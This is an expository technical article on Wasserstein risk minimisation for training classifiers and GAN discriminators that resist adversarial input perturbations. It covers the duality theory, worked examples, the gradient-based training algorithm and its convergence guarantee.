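# Wasserstein risk minimisation for training robust classifiers and GAN discriminators

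## Classifiers, discriminators and the Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM) trains machine-learning models to keep working when someone tampers with their inputs. It fits a model to the worst data that an imagined adversary could produce by altering the training data, whereas ordinary training uses the training data as it is. The adversary's total change is limited, and is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the work needed to turn one probability distribution into another. The method was developed around image classifiers, but it also applies to the discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a classifier that tries to tell real data from generated data.

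### Average loss and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input $x$, for instance an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a label. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$, and a loss function $\ell(\theta; (x,y))$ scores how badly the output misses the correct label $y$. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Ideally one would minimise the expected loss, or risk, over the distribution $P_0$ that the data come from. Nobody knows $P_0$, so training settles for the average over $n$ examples:

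$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It replaces $P_0$ with the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which puts weight $1/n$ on each training example.

A low average loss guarantees very little about inputs very close to the training examples. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using ERM and four methods meant to add robustness. Every network classified at least 99% of the test images correctly, and differences appeared only when the networks were attacked with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets them wrong.

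An attacker can find a small input change that raises the loss by using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, rather than the parameters as in training. The fast gradient sign method treats the loss as linear around $x$ and shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This works because the small effects add up across pixels. Suppose the loss changes at a rate of 0.1 per unit in each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and the attacker shifts each pixel by 0.1. If every shift raises the loss, the total increase is 784 × 0.01, or 7.84. If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical change is about 0.28. A network can therefore be robust to random noise and still fail badly against a deliberate change of the same size.

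Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same attack in several steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current input and moves the input a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the input is then more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, the attacker moves it to the nearest point within that limit. The steps increase the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate than "descent", and some papers write "projected gradient method" instead. PGD is a pointwise attack because the limit applies to each input separately.

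Standard adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. For each batch of examples, the training program runs the attack against the current model and then updates the parameters on the attacked copies, with their correct labels. Madry and colleagues observed in 2017 that such procedures try to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\max_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta; (X+u,\, Y))\Big],$$

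that is, to minimise the expected value of the largest loss inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each input. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ decides the shape of the ball. The maximum norm caps the change in every pixel, while the Euclidean norm caps the total.

The inner maximum is hard to find. For a deep network, the loss can have many local peaks as a function of the input, and a gradient attack may stop at a minor one. Sinha and colleagues, building on earlier work by Katz and others, prove that finding the true maximum is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, the common kind that output zero for negative values. A model that withstands PGD may therefore still be vulnerable to a better attack. Adversarially trained networks also often do much worse on test images than on training images, as Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) stress in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*.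 They limited how strongly each layer can stretch its input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this raised one network's accuracy on attacked test images by 9 points after fast-gradient training and by 11 after training on the iterated attack. Gains of that size suggest that a good part of the robustness without this limit was specific to the training images.

### The discriminator as a classifier

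A GAN consists of two networks with opposed aims. The generator $G$ turns random noise $\xi$ into a sample such as an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. If $P_r$ is the distribution of real data, the two play the game that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_r}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[\log(1-D(G(\xi)))].$$

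With the generator fixed, training the discriminator is ordinary binary classification. Maximising the expression over $D$ is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss on a data set that is half real images and half fakes, and in practice the program averages over samples, as in ERM. Unlike in ordinary classification, the "fake" class keeps changing, because each update of the generator replaces the old fakes with slightly different ones.

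Users of a GAN mostly want the generator, and the discriminator's role is to supply a gradient for training it. This gradient describes how $D$'s output would change if the pixels of a fake changed, and an attacker on $D$ would compute the same gradient. If meaningless changes to a fake can raise $D$'s output, the generator can learn to produce them, so robustness matters even when no outsider is attacking $D$.

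A second difficulty, the one that first brought the Wasserstein distance into GANs, is that against the best discriminator, the generator minimises a quantity that stays at its maximum as long as real and generated data do not overlap. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is $D(x)=p_r(x)/(p_r(x)+p_G(x))$, where $p_r$ and $p_G$ are the densities of real and generated data. With this $D$, the value of the game is $2\,\mathrm{JS}(P_r,P_G)-\log 4$, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. It ranges from 0 when they coincide to $\log 2$ when they do not overlap.

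*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates this with two parallel lines. Let the real data be uniform on a vertical segment, and let the generator produce an identical segment at horizontal distance $a$. For every nonzero $a$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is infinite. Both are therefore the same at $a = 0.1$ as at $a = 10$, whereas the Wasserstein distance is $|a|$, which shrinks as the generator gets closer to the data. The example is relevant to image generation because real and generated images probably each occupy a thin region of the space of all pixel arrays, and two such regions rarely overlap by accident.

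### Moving mass from one distribution to another

Picture a distribution as a pile of sand, and ask what it would cost to reshape the pile into another. The answer depends on the transport cost $c(z,z')$, the price of moving one unit of mass from $z$ to $z'$. It also depends on the plan, because there are many ways to send the sand where it has to go. A plan is a coupling: a joint distribution $M$ over pairs $(Z,Z')$ in which $Z$ on its own follows the distribution $P$ and $Z'$ on its own follows $Q$. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan,

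$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf\big\{\, \mathbb{E}[c(Z,Z')] \;:\; Z\sim P,\; Z'\sim Q \,\big\},$$

where the infimum, the lowest value that the cost can reach or approach, runs over all couplings $M$ of the pair.

For example, let $P$ put half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and let $Q$ put half at 1 and half at 3. A transport plan is determined by the mass $t \in [0, ½]$ that moves from 0 to 1. The remaining mass at 0, ½ − t, goes to 3. Of the mass at 1, ½ − t stays put and $t$ goes to 3.

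Take first the squared distance as the cost. The total is

$$t\cdot 1 + \left(\tfrac12-t\right)\cdot 9 + \left(\tfrac12-t\right)\cdot 0 + t\cdot 4 = 4.5-4t,$$

which is smallest at $t = ½$, so $W_c(P,Q) = 2.5$. The cheapest plan shifts everything a moderate way, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 3. Leaving the mass at 1 alone and hauling the other half from 0 to 3 would cost 4.5. With the plain distance as the cost, the total is $t + 3(½ − t) + 2t = 1.5$ whatever $t$ is, and every plan is equally good. Squaring makes long hauls disproportionately expensive.

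WRM usually uses the squared Euclidean distance, while the Wasserstein GAN uses the unsquared distance. In the squared case, textbooks often take a square root at the end, which would give about 1.58 here. Sinha and colleagues do not, so their distances are in squared units, and an average squared distance of $\rho$ corresponds to a typical movement of $\sqrt{\rho}$.

The cost function is also the place to say what the adversary may not do. For a classifier, a data point is an input together with its label, and an adversary free to rewrite labels could ruin any model. Sinha and colleagues rule this out with the cost

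$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \|x-x'\|_2^2 + \infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\},$$

under which moving an image costs the squared distance and changing its label costs infinitely much. The same device can confine the changes to one patch of an image, by making changes outside it infinitely expensive.

### The dual form and the Wasserstein GAN

For high-dimensional data, nobody can search through all couplings. When the cost is the plain distance, there is a way round, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality:

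$$W(P,Q) = \sup_{\|f\|_{L}\le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f].$$

The supremum runs over all functions $f$ with Lipschitz constant at most 1, meaning that the output of $f$ never changes by more than its input does. The supremum is at most the Wasserstein distance because, for any coupling, $\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]$ is the average of $f(Z)-f(Z')$, which cannot exceed the average distance between $Z$ and $Z'$. The harder half of the theorem is that the best $f$ attains this bound. In the small example, $f(x) = -x$ has mean −0.5 under $P$ and −2 under $Q$, a difference of 1.5, as before.

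The Wasserstein GAN uses a neural network, called the critic, as $f$. The critic outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, and training maximises its average score on real data minus its average score on generated data. The generator then follows the critic's gradient to shrink this difference. The exact Lipschitz bound matters little, because with a bound of $K$ instead of 1, the largest attainable difference is $K$ times the Wasserstein distance and the generator's gradient still points the same way.

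The critic's slope must have some limit, because otherwise the critic could increase the difference between its average scores on real and generated data without bound. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, which they called "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". Later designs mostly use gradient penalties, which are training terms that penalise steep slopes. Arjovsky and colleagues also updated the critic five times for every update of the generator. In a conventional GAN, a discriminator that gets too good is a problem because it saturates and its gradient vanishes. When they trained both kinds of network to the optimum on two separate Gaussian distributions, the discriminator saturated in this way, while the critic learned a nearly straight slope that gave a usable gradient everywhere.

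Wasserstein GANs and WRM use the Wasserstein distance for different purposes, so a Wasserstein GAN is not automatically robust in the sense of WRM. In the GAN, the distance measures how far the generated data are from the real data, and the generator is trained to reduce it. In WRM, the distance measures how far an adversary has moved the data from where they started, and it serves as a limit on that movement. The two uses are related through the Lipschitz constant, and both can appear in one model.

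### The Wasserstein ball

To use the distance as a limit, fix a radius $\rho$ and consider every distribution within it. This is the Wasserstein ball around $P_0$, the set of all $P$ with $W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho$. WRM aims to minimise the worst-case risk over the ball:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

With the squared Euclidean cost, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ has an average cost of $\varepsilon^2$. A Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho = \varepsilon^2$ therefore contains every distribution that a Euclidean pointwise attack of size $\varepsilon$ can produce. The Wasserstein adversary can do more, because the ball limits only the average cost. With 10,000 training examples, it could leave 9,999 unchanged and move the remaining one by $100\varepsilon$.

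The ball is defined with the Wasserstein distance because this distance stays small when examples move slightly, whereas the divergences that statisticians had used before can become infinite. An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities at each point, $D_f(P\|Q)=\sum_z Q(z)\,f\big(P(z)/Q(z)\big)$ for some convex function $f$; the best-known example is the KL divergence. For a training set with just two examples, at 0 and at 1, each with weight ½, changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a KL divergence of about 0.02. Moving the second example from 1 to 1.01 gives an infinite KL divergence, because the training distribution had no mass at 1.01 and the ratio has a zero denominator. The Wasserstein distance with squared cost is 0.1 for the reweighting, since a tenth of the mass has to move from 1 to 0, and 0.00005 for the shift.

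A KL ball around the training set contains only reweighted versions of that set. An adversary restricted to this ball can make a model attend to rare or difficult examples, which helps protect against shifts in the make-up of a population, but it cannot present the model with new images, such as adversarial examples. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that include such images, and slightly altered training images add the least to the Wasserstein distance.

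Some f-divergences, such as total variation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, stay finite when new points appear. But they don't account for the distance between points, so replacing a photograph with static counts as no larger a change than altering one pixel by one shade. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion through theory, finding close links between Wasserstein balls and standard adversarial training but no comparably strong link for divergence balls.

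### Where the method came from

The idea of preparing for every distribution in a set was applied to neural networks only after it had been developed in distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research. When the data may be unreliable, this approach chooses the decision with the best worst-case performance over a set of plausible distributions. Early work defined that set by constraints on means and variances, or by an f-divergence. Esfahani and Kuhn used Wasserstein balls in 2015, and in 2016 Blanchet and Murthy proved a general duality result that replaces a search over distributions with a search over individual points.

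For convex losses of a suitable form, the worst-case risk can be written without an adversary. Take a linear classifier with the logistic loss, fixed labels, and the Euclidean distance as the cost. The loss rises by at most $\|\theta\|$ for each unit of distance that an input moves, so a budget of $\rho$ can raise the average loss by at most $\rho\|\theta\|$. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this bound by moving a very small fraction of the mass very far in the direction that increases the loss. The worst-case risk is therefore the ordinary average loss plus $\rho\|\theta\|$, and robust training becomes ERM with a penalty on large weights. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Esfahani and Kuhn derived this for logistic regression in 2015. No such formula covers a deep network, whose loss is not convex in its input.

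Sinha and colleagues applied the framework to neural networks by replacing the fixed limit on transport with a fixed penalty per unit of transport, which makes the problem manageable when the loss is smooth and the penalty is large. They promised guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness. At about the same time, Lee and Raginsky (2018), in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein distances*, studied the version with the fixed limit and proved bounds on how well its solutions generalise from the training sample to new data. Their contribution is statistical theory, and the training algorithm that others later tested and extended is the one Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2017.

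Sinha and colleagues call their algorithm "WRM" throughout and never say what the letters stand for. Farnia and colleagues expanded the name to "Wasserstein risk minimization" in November 2018, though it is unclear whether they were the first. A year later, the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) described the method at length but still included a footnote saying that its authors were "not entirely sure what WRM stands for".

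## From a worst-case distribution to a worst-case input

Computing the worst-case risk directly would require searching through every distribution in the Wasserstein ball, and a distribution over images has infinitely many parameters. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls this inner search "nature's subproblem". A duality result reduces it to a search over a single number, the penalty $\gamma$, and a separate search at each data point for its most damaging replacement.

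### The duality result

The search at one data point $z_0$ defines the surrogate loss:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_{z}\,\{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z,z_0)\}.$$

The adversary may replace $z_0$ with any $z$, but incurs a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of transport cost. Leaving $z_0$ unchanged incurs no penalty, so the surrogate loss is never below the ordinary loss. A larger $\gamma$ increases the penalty for every change and weakens the adversary.

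Let $Q$ be the distribution at the centre of the ball, either the true $P_0$ or the training set $\hat P_n$. Proposition 1 of Sinha and colleagues covers continuous losses and costs and has two forms. The constrained form holds for every radius $\rho>0$:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] = \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\big\}.$$

The penalised form holds for every $\gamma\ge 0$:

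$$\sup_{P}\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] - \gamma W_c(P,Q)\big\} = \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)].$$

Distributions appear only on the left side of the penalised form. If $Q$ is a training set of $n$ examples, the right side is the average of $n$ surrogate losses, and a program can compute each one separately.

### Deriving the penalised form

Start with a fixed $P$. Subtracting the cost of the cheapest plan $M$ from $Q$ to $P$ is the same as taking the largest difference over all plans. Under every such plan $Z$ follows $P$, so the loss can go inside the same expectation:

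$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] - \gamma W_c(P,Q) = \sup_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_M[\ell(\theta;Z) - \gamma c(Z,Z_0)].$$

If $P$ can vary as well, the plan must still start from $Q$ but can end at any distribution. The adversary can therefore choose any joint distribution of $(Z,Z_0)$ in which $Z_0$ follows $Q$. This is the same as choosing a rule, possibly a random one, for where to send each $z_0$.

By definition, $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)\le\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)$ for every $z$, so no rule can do better than the surrogate loss at any point. Averaging over $Q$ gives the upper bound $\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]$. The adversary attains this bound by sending each $z_0$ to a $z$ that maximises the difference. If no maximum exists, the adversary can choose a $z$ within $\delta$ of the supremum for any $\delta>0$, which brings the average within $\delta$ of the bound. The two sides are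 therefore equal.

Exchanging the supremum and the expectation in the last step requires only one choice per training point when the training set is finite, but when $Q$ is continuous, the choices must also form an integrable function. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) makes this exchange its central condition and shows that the duality holds exactly when the exchange is valid.

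### From the penalised to the constrained form

One half of the constrained form takes a line. For any $P$ in the ball, $\rho - W_c(P,Q)$ is at least zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] + \gamma\big(\rho - W_c(P,Q)\big) \le \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)].$$

This holds for every $\gamma$, including badly chosen ones.

It remains to show that the best $\gamma$ leaves no gap. Sinha and colleagues get this from a general theorem of convex optimisation, while Zhang and colleagues need only the curve $L(\rho)$, the worst-case risk at radius $\rho$. This curve never falls as $\rho$ grows, and it is concave. The concavity follows from taking an equal mixture of a distribution from the ball of radius $\rho_1$ and one from the ball of radius $\rho_2$. The mixture's expected loss is the average of the two losses, and its distance from $Q$ is at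 most the average of the two radii.

The worst-case risk $L(\rho)$ is concave in the radius $\rho$, so its graph is the lower edge of its tangent lines. The tangent with slope $\gamma$ meets the vertical axis at the largest value of $L(\rho)-\gamma\rho$, which is the penalised worst case, $\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma]$. Its height at $\rho$ is therefore $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma]$. The lowest tangent at a given radius touches the curve there, so the best $\gamma$ is the slope of $L$ at that radius, or the rate at which the worst-case risk rises as the radius increases.

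The argument can fail at $\rho=0$. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loss that is 0 at the origin and 1 everywhere else, with all the data at the origin. The worst-case risk is 0 at radius zero but 1 at any positive radius, since moving the data any distance from the origin, however short, raises the loss to 1. The formula on the right gives 1 in both cases.

### A surrogate loss worked out

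Take a single number $z$ as the data point, with loss $z^2/2$, cost $(z-z_0)^2$, $\gamma=2$ and $z_0=1$. The adversary maximises

$$\frac{z^2}{2} - 2(z-1)^2.$$

The derivative, $z-4(z-1)$, is zero at $z=4/3$. The loss there is 8/9 and the penalty for the adversary's move is $2\times 1/9 = 2/9$, so the surrogate loss is 2/3, compared with an original loss of 1/2.

For a general penalty the expression is $(\tfrac12-\gamma)z^2+2\gamma z-\gamma$. As long as $\gamma$ is above 1/2, this is a parabola that opens downwards, with its peak at $z=2\gamma/(2\gamma-1)$ and a height of $\gamma/(2\gamma-1)$. At $\gamma=1$ the adversary moves the point to 2 and the surrogate loss is 1. At $\gamma=0.6$ the point goes to 6 and the surrogate loss is 3, and at $\gamma=0.51$ they are 51 and 25.5. Below 1/2 the parabola opens upwards, every further step earns more than it costs, and the supremum is infinite. (At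 exactly 1/2 the expression is $z-\tfrac12$, which has no upper limit either.)

The constrained worst-case risk is infinite when no penalty $\gamma$ is high enough to keep the surrogate loss finite. If the surrogate is infinite at only some penalties, the risk is still finite, because the infimum over $\gamma$ passes over those values. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) express this condition through the growth rate of the loss relative to the transport cost. With a loss of $z^4$ and the squared cost, for instance, the adversary can move a fraction $\rho/t^2$ of the mass a distance $t$. The transport cost is then $\rho$, and the average loss rises by roughly $\rho t^2$, which grows without limit as $t$ does.

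Pixel values have a fixed range, so for images the supremum is finite if the loss is continuous. A small $\gamma$ is still a problem, because the penalty may be too weak to give the penalised loss a single peak.

### Fixing the price instead of the budget

WRM in its 2017 form keeps $\gamma$ fixed and minimises the average surrogate loss. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up a prescribed amount $\rho$ of robustness, but it allows the attack on each image to be computed separately, which suits training on small batches. If $\rho$ were fixed instead, perturbing one image more would leave less perturbation for the others, so the worst-case attack on a small batch would depend on the whole training set.

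When $\gamma$ is fixed, the amount of robustness depends on the model. The adversary moves each input to maximise the loss minus $\gamma$ times the squared distance moved. The average squared distance, called the achieved radius, changes as the model trains, and usually differs between two networks trained with the same $\gamma$. For their comparisons, Sinha and colleagues therefore trained with WRM first, measured the achieved radius, and used its square root as the attack size $\varepsilon$ for the other methods.

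A wide range of penalties $\gamma$ can give the same radius, while a small change in $\gamma$ can make the radius jump. Suppose a classifier gets four images right, and the nearest misclassified points lie at distances of 0.5, 1.2, 1.5 and 3. With the squared cost, the transport costs of moving the images across the boundary are 0.25, 1.44, 2.25 and 9. Let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The surrogate loss of an image with crossing cost $d$ is then $\max\{0, 1-\gamma d\}$, and the adversary moves exactly those images for which $d$ is below $1/\gamma$. Any $\gamma$ between 0.112 and 0.444 produces the same attack, in which three images cross and the achieved radius is 0.985. Just below $\gamma = 1/9$ the fourth image crosses too, and the radius jumps to 3.235. No choice of $\gamma$ can give a radius of 2 except $\gamma = 1/9$, where the adversary is indifferent between moving the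 fourth image and leaving it in place. With smooth losses the radius usually changes less abruptly, but it still has to be measured.

In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, Staib and Jegelka object that no closed-form rule gives the penalty for a desired level of robustness. When they ran WRM for comparison, they tried nine values between 0.0001 and 1 and kept the one that performed best. Their own algorithm keeps the budget and stores an allowance for each training image, which it updates whenever the image appears in a batch.

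For a given model and fixed $\gamma$, the best penalised attack is also the exact worst case within a Wasserstein ball. The ball's radius $\hat\rho$ is not chosen in advance, but is the attack's Wasserstein distance from the data distribution. Any other distribution within this radius incurs no larger penalty, so if its expected loss were higher, its penalised value would be higher too, and the attack would not be the best.

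### The pointwise adversary as a special case

A pointwise attack of size $\varepsilon$ also corresponds to a Wasserstein ball, one in which the distance is the longest move in a transport plan instead of an average. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ averages the $p$-th power of the distance moved and takes the $p$-th root at the end. As $p$ grows, long moves weigh more and more, and in the limit of infinite order only the longest one counts:

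$$W_\infty(P,Q) = \inf_{M}\; \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(Z,Z_0)\sim M} \|Z-Z_0\|.$$

The essential supremum is the maximum, ignoring moves of probability zero. In a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ under this distance, each point has its own allowance and cannot pass on what it does not use. Zhang and colleagues prove, for continuous costs, that the worst-case risk over this ball is the average of the separate pointwise maxima:

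$$\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] = \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sup_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;Z+u)\Big].$$

With labels held fixed, the right side is the objective that Madry and colleagues identified behind standard adversarial training.

A Wasserstein ball of finite order contains the infinite-order ball of the same radius, just as the squared-cost ball of radius $\rho=\varepsilon^2$ contains every pointwise attack of size $\varepsilon$. The worst-case risk over the finite-order ball is therefore at least as high. Staib and Jegelka prove this inequality for every order, with equality at infinity. A low worst-case risk over the finite-order ball thus also bounds the loss under the pointwise attack, but the reverse does not hold.

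The four images show how much the two adversaries can differ. With $\varepsilon=1$, the pointwise attack moves only the nearest image across the boundary, for an error rate of 25%. The other three are out of reach, so its allowance on them is wasted. The distributional adversary with $\rho=1$ has four units of transport in total and starts with the image that needs the least. The first three need 3.94 units together. The remaining 0.06 is enough to move 1/150 of the fourth, because a distribution may move a small part of an example's weight and leave the rest in place. The worst-case error rate is therefore about 75.2%. The constrained form of the duality gives the same number at $\gamma=1/9$, where the right side is 0.111 + 0.641.

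In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that this greedy order is optimal for the error rate, where the problem is a fractional knapsack. They also find that the two adversaries can favour different classifiers. At a small enough radius, the worst-case error rate is the ordinary error rate plus $\rho/\eta$, where the margin $\eta$ is the shortest distance from a correctly classified example to the decision boundary. The best classifier is therefore the one with the largest margin among those that make the fewest errors. Under a small pointwise attack, all classifiers that separate the data with a margin above the attack size are equally good, and the training algorithm determines which one is chosen.

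For losses that are Lipschitz in the input, Staib and Jegelka show that an adversary who must move each example whole, rather than split it, does worse by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. They also trained on MNIST with orders 2, 3, 4 and 7 and a common budget of 0.1. As the order rose, the allowances for individual training images gathered around 0.1, so the finite-order adversary approached the pointwise one.

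The difference between pointwise and distributional attacks is large on real networks too. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of networks that do well against pointwise attacks. With a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm, average accuracy was 57.66% under a strong pointwise attack and 45.46% under a distributional attack of order 2. With a Euclidean budget of 1/2, the figures were 75.78% and 61.69%.

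These attacks were only approximate searches, though, and their advantage depended on how the search divided the perturbation budget among images. When Bai and colleagues guided the distributional attack with the cross-entropy loss, accuracy in the maximum-norm test was 61.32%, so the nominally stronger adversary did less damage than the pointwise one. With that loss, the attack keeps using its budget on images that the network already misclassifies. The version that reduced accuracy to 45.46% used a loss that is zero on such images, which left more of the budget for the others. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) later improved distributional robustness by fine-tuning trained networks, while pointwise robustness stayed at its original level. The gains were smaller for networks that had already trained on 20 to 100 million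 synthetic images.

### Why the adversary leaves labels alone

All of this assumes that changing a label has infinite cost. Suppose instead that it cost one unit, with $\gamma=2$, so that the adversary incurred a penalty of 2 for each change. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.01. If the adversary changes the label to one with a probability of 0.01, the loss rises to about 4.6, an increase far larger than the penalty. The adversary would therefore relabel every confidently classified example, and training would discourage confident predictions even when they are correct.

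The infinite cost removes every plan that relabels even a tiny fraction of the data, so the surrogate loss becomes a search over inputs alone:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;(x_0,y_0)) = \sup_{x}\,\{\ell(\theta;(x,y_0)) - \gamma\,\|x-x_0\|_2^2\}.$$

Proposition 1 is stated for finite costs, but Sinha and colleagues say that their results extend to infinite costs with minor modifications. The proof by Zhang and colleagues allows infinite costs from the outset. They define $0\cdot\infty$ as infinite, so relabelling is still forbidden at $\gamma=0$, when all other moves incur no penalty.

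The ban also fixes the proportions of the classes. If a tenth of the training images are sevens, a tenth of the examples are sevens in every distribution at a finite distance from the training set. WRM with this cost therefore prepares a classifier for altered images, but not for a population in which sevens are more common.

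## The training algorithm and the smoothness it needs

WRM minimises the average surrogate loss, and each surrogate loss is itself a maximum that the training program has to find. Sinha and colleagues handle this with one loop inside another. Each round of the outer loop goes as follows:

1. Draw a training example $(x_0,y_0)$.
2. Start at $x=x_0$ and repeat a gradient ascent step on the loss minus the penalty, $x \leftarrow x+\eta\,[\nabla_x\ell(\theta;(x,y_0))-2\gamma(x-x_0)]$. Call the end point $\hat x$.
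3. Update the weights at that point, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;(\hat x,y_0))$.

The inner loop is close to a PGD attack without the projection. Instead, the term $-2\gamma(x-x_0)$ pulls the input back towards $x_0$, more strongly the further it has moved. The ascent stops where this pull balances the gradient of the loss, at $\hat x-x_0=\nabla_x\ell/(2\gamma)$, so images move further where the loss is steeper.

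Each ascent step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, and the experiments used 15 steps per update. Sinha and colleagues report that a simple TensorFlow implementation takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

Step 3 treats $\hat x$ as fixed, although it depends on the weights. This gives the correct gradient if $\hat x$ is an exact peak of the penalised loss, because a small shift in $\hat x$ then has no first-order effect on that loss (Danskin's theorem). We can check this on the one-number example of the previous section, with $\gamma=2$ and $z_0=1$, by adding a weight $\theta$ so that the loss is $\theta z^2/2$. The surrogate loss is then $2\theta/(4-\theta)$, and its slope at $\theta=1$ is 8/9. The adversary moves the point to $z=4/3$, where the slope of the original loss in $\theta$ is $z^2/2$, also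 8/9, compared with 1/2 at $z_0$.

### How large the penalty has to be

Gradient ascent is only reliable if the penalised loss has a single peak. Suppose that the loss is smooth in its input, in the sense that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Then the loss can rise above its tangent plane only quadratically:

$$\ell(z')\le \ell(z)+\nabla\ell(z)^{\top}(z'-z)+\tfrac{L}{2}\|z'-z\|^2.$$

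The squared distance has an exact expansion of the same shape:

$$\|z'-z_0\|^2=\|z-z_0\|^2+2(z-z_0)^{\top}(z'-z)+\|z'-z\|^2.$$

Subtracting $\gamma$ times the second line from the first gives, for the penalised loss $f(z)=\ell(z)-\gamma\|z-z_0\|^2$,

$$f(z')\le f(z)+\nabla f(z)^{\top}(z'-z)-\tfrac{2\gamma-L}{2}\|z'-z\|^2.$$

If $2\gamma>L$, the function $f$ is strongly concave with constant $\mu=2\gamma-L$, meaning that it curves away below each of its tangent planes. It therefore has exactly one maximiser.

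The condition is therefore $\gamma>L/2$. Sinha and colleagues state it as $\gamma>L$ because their theory assumes a transport cost with curvature of at least 1, such as half the squared distance. Their experiments use the whole squared distance, which has curvature 2. In the one-number example, $L$ is 1 and the parabola turned over at $\gamma=1/2$, which equals $L/2$.

When $\gamma$ is just above the threshold, there is only one peak, but gradient ascent can take very many steps to get close to it. With steps of size $1/(2\gamma+L)$, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the peak by at most $2L/(2\gamma+L)$. At $\gamma=L$ this factor is 2/3, so six steps cut the distance at least tenfold. At $\gamma=0.51L$ it is about 0.99, so as much as 86% of the distance may remain after 15 steps.

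### The convergence theorem

Strong concavity also keeps the peak from jumping when the weights change. If the input gradient changes at a rate of at most $L_{z\theta}$ as the weights move, the peak moves at a rate of at most $L_{z\theta}/\mu$. The average surrogate loss $F(\theta)$ is then smooth in the weights, with constant

$$L_F=L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{L_{\theta z}L_{z\theta}}{\mu},$$

where $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta z}$ limit how fast the weight gradient changes as the weights and the input move. Once $F$ is smooth, the standard analysis of stochastic gradient descent goes through almost unchanged.

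That is how Sinha and colleagues prove their Theorem 2. Let $\Delta$ bound how far $F$ can fall from its starting value, let $\sigma^2$ bound the variance that comes from drawing examples at random, and suppose that the inner loop always gets within $\delta$ of the true maximum. With a suitable constant learning rate, $T$ updates satisfy

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_F\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\mu}\,\delta.$$

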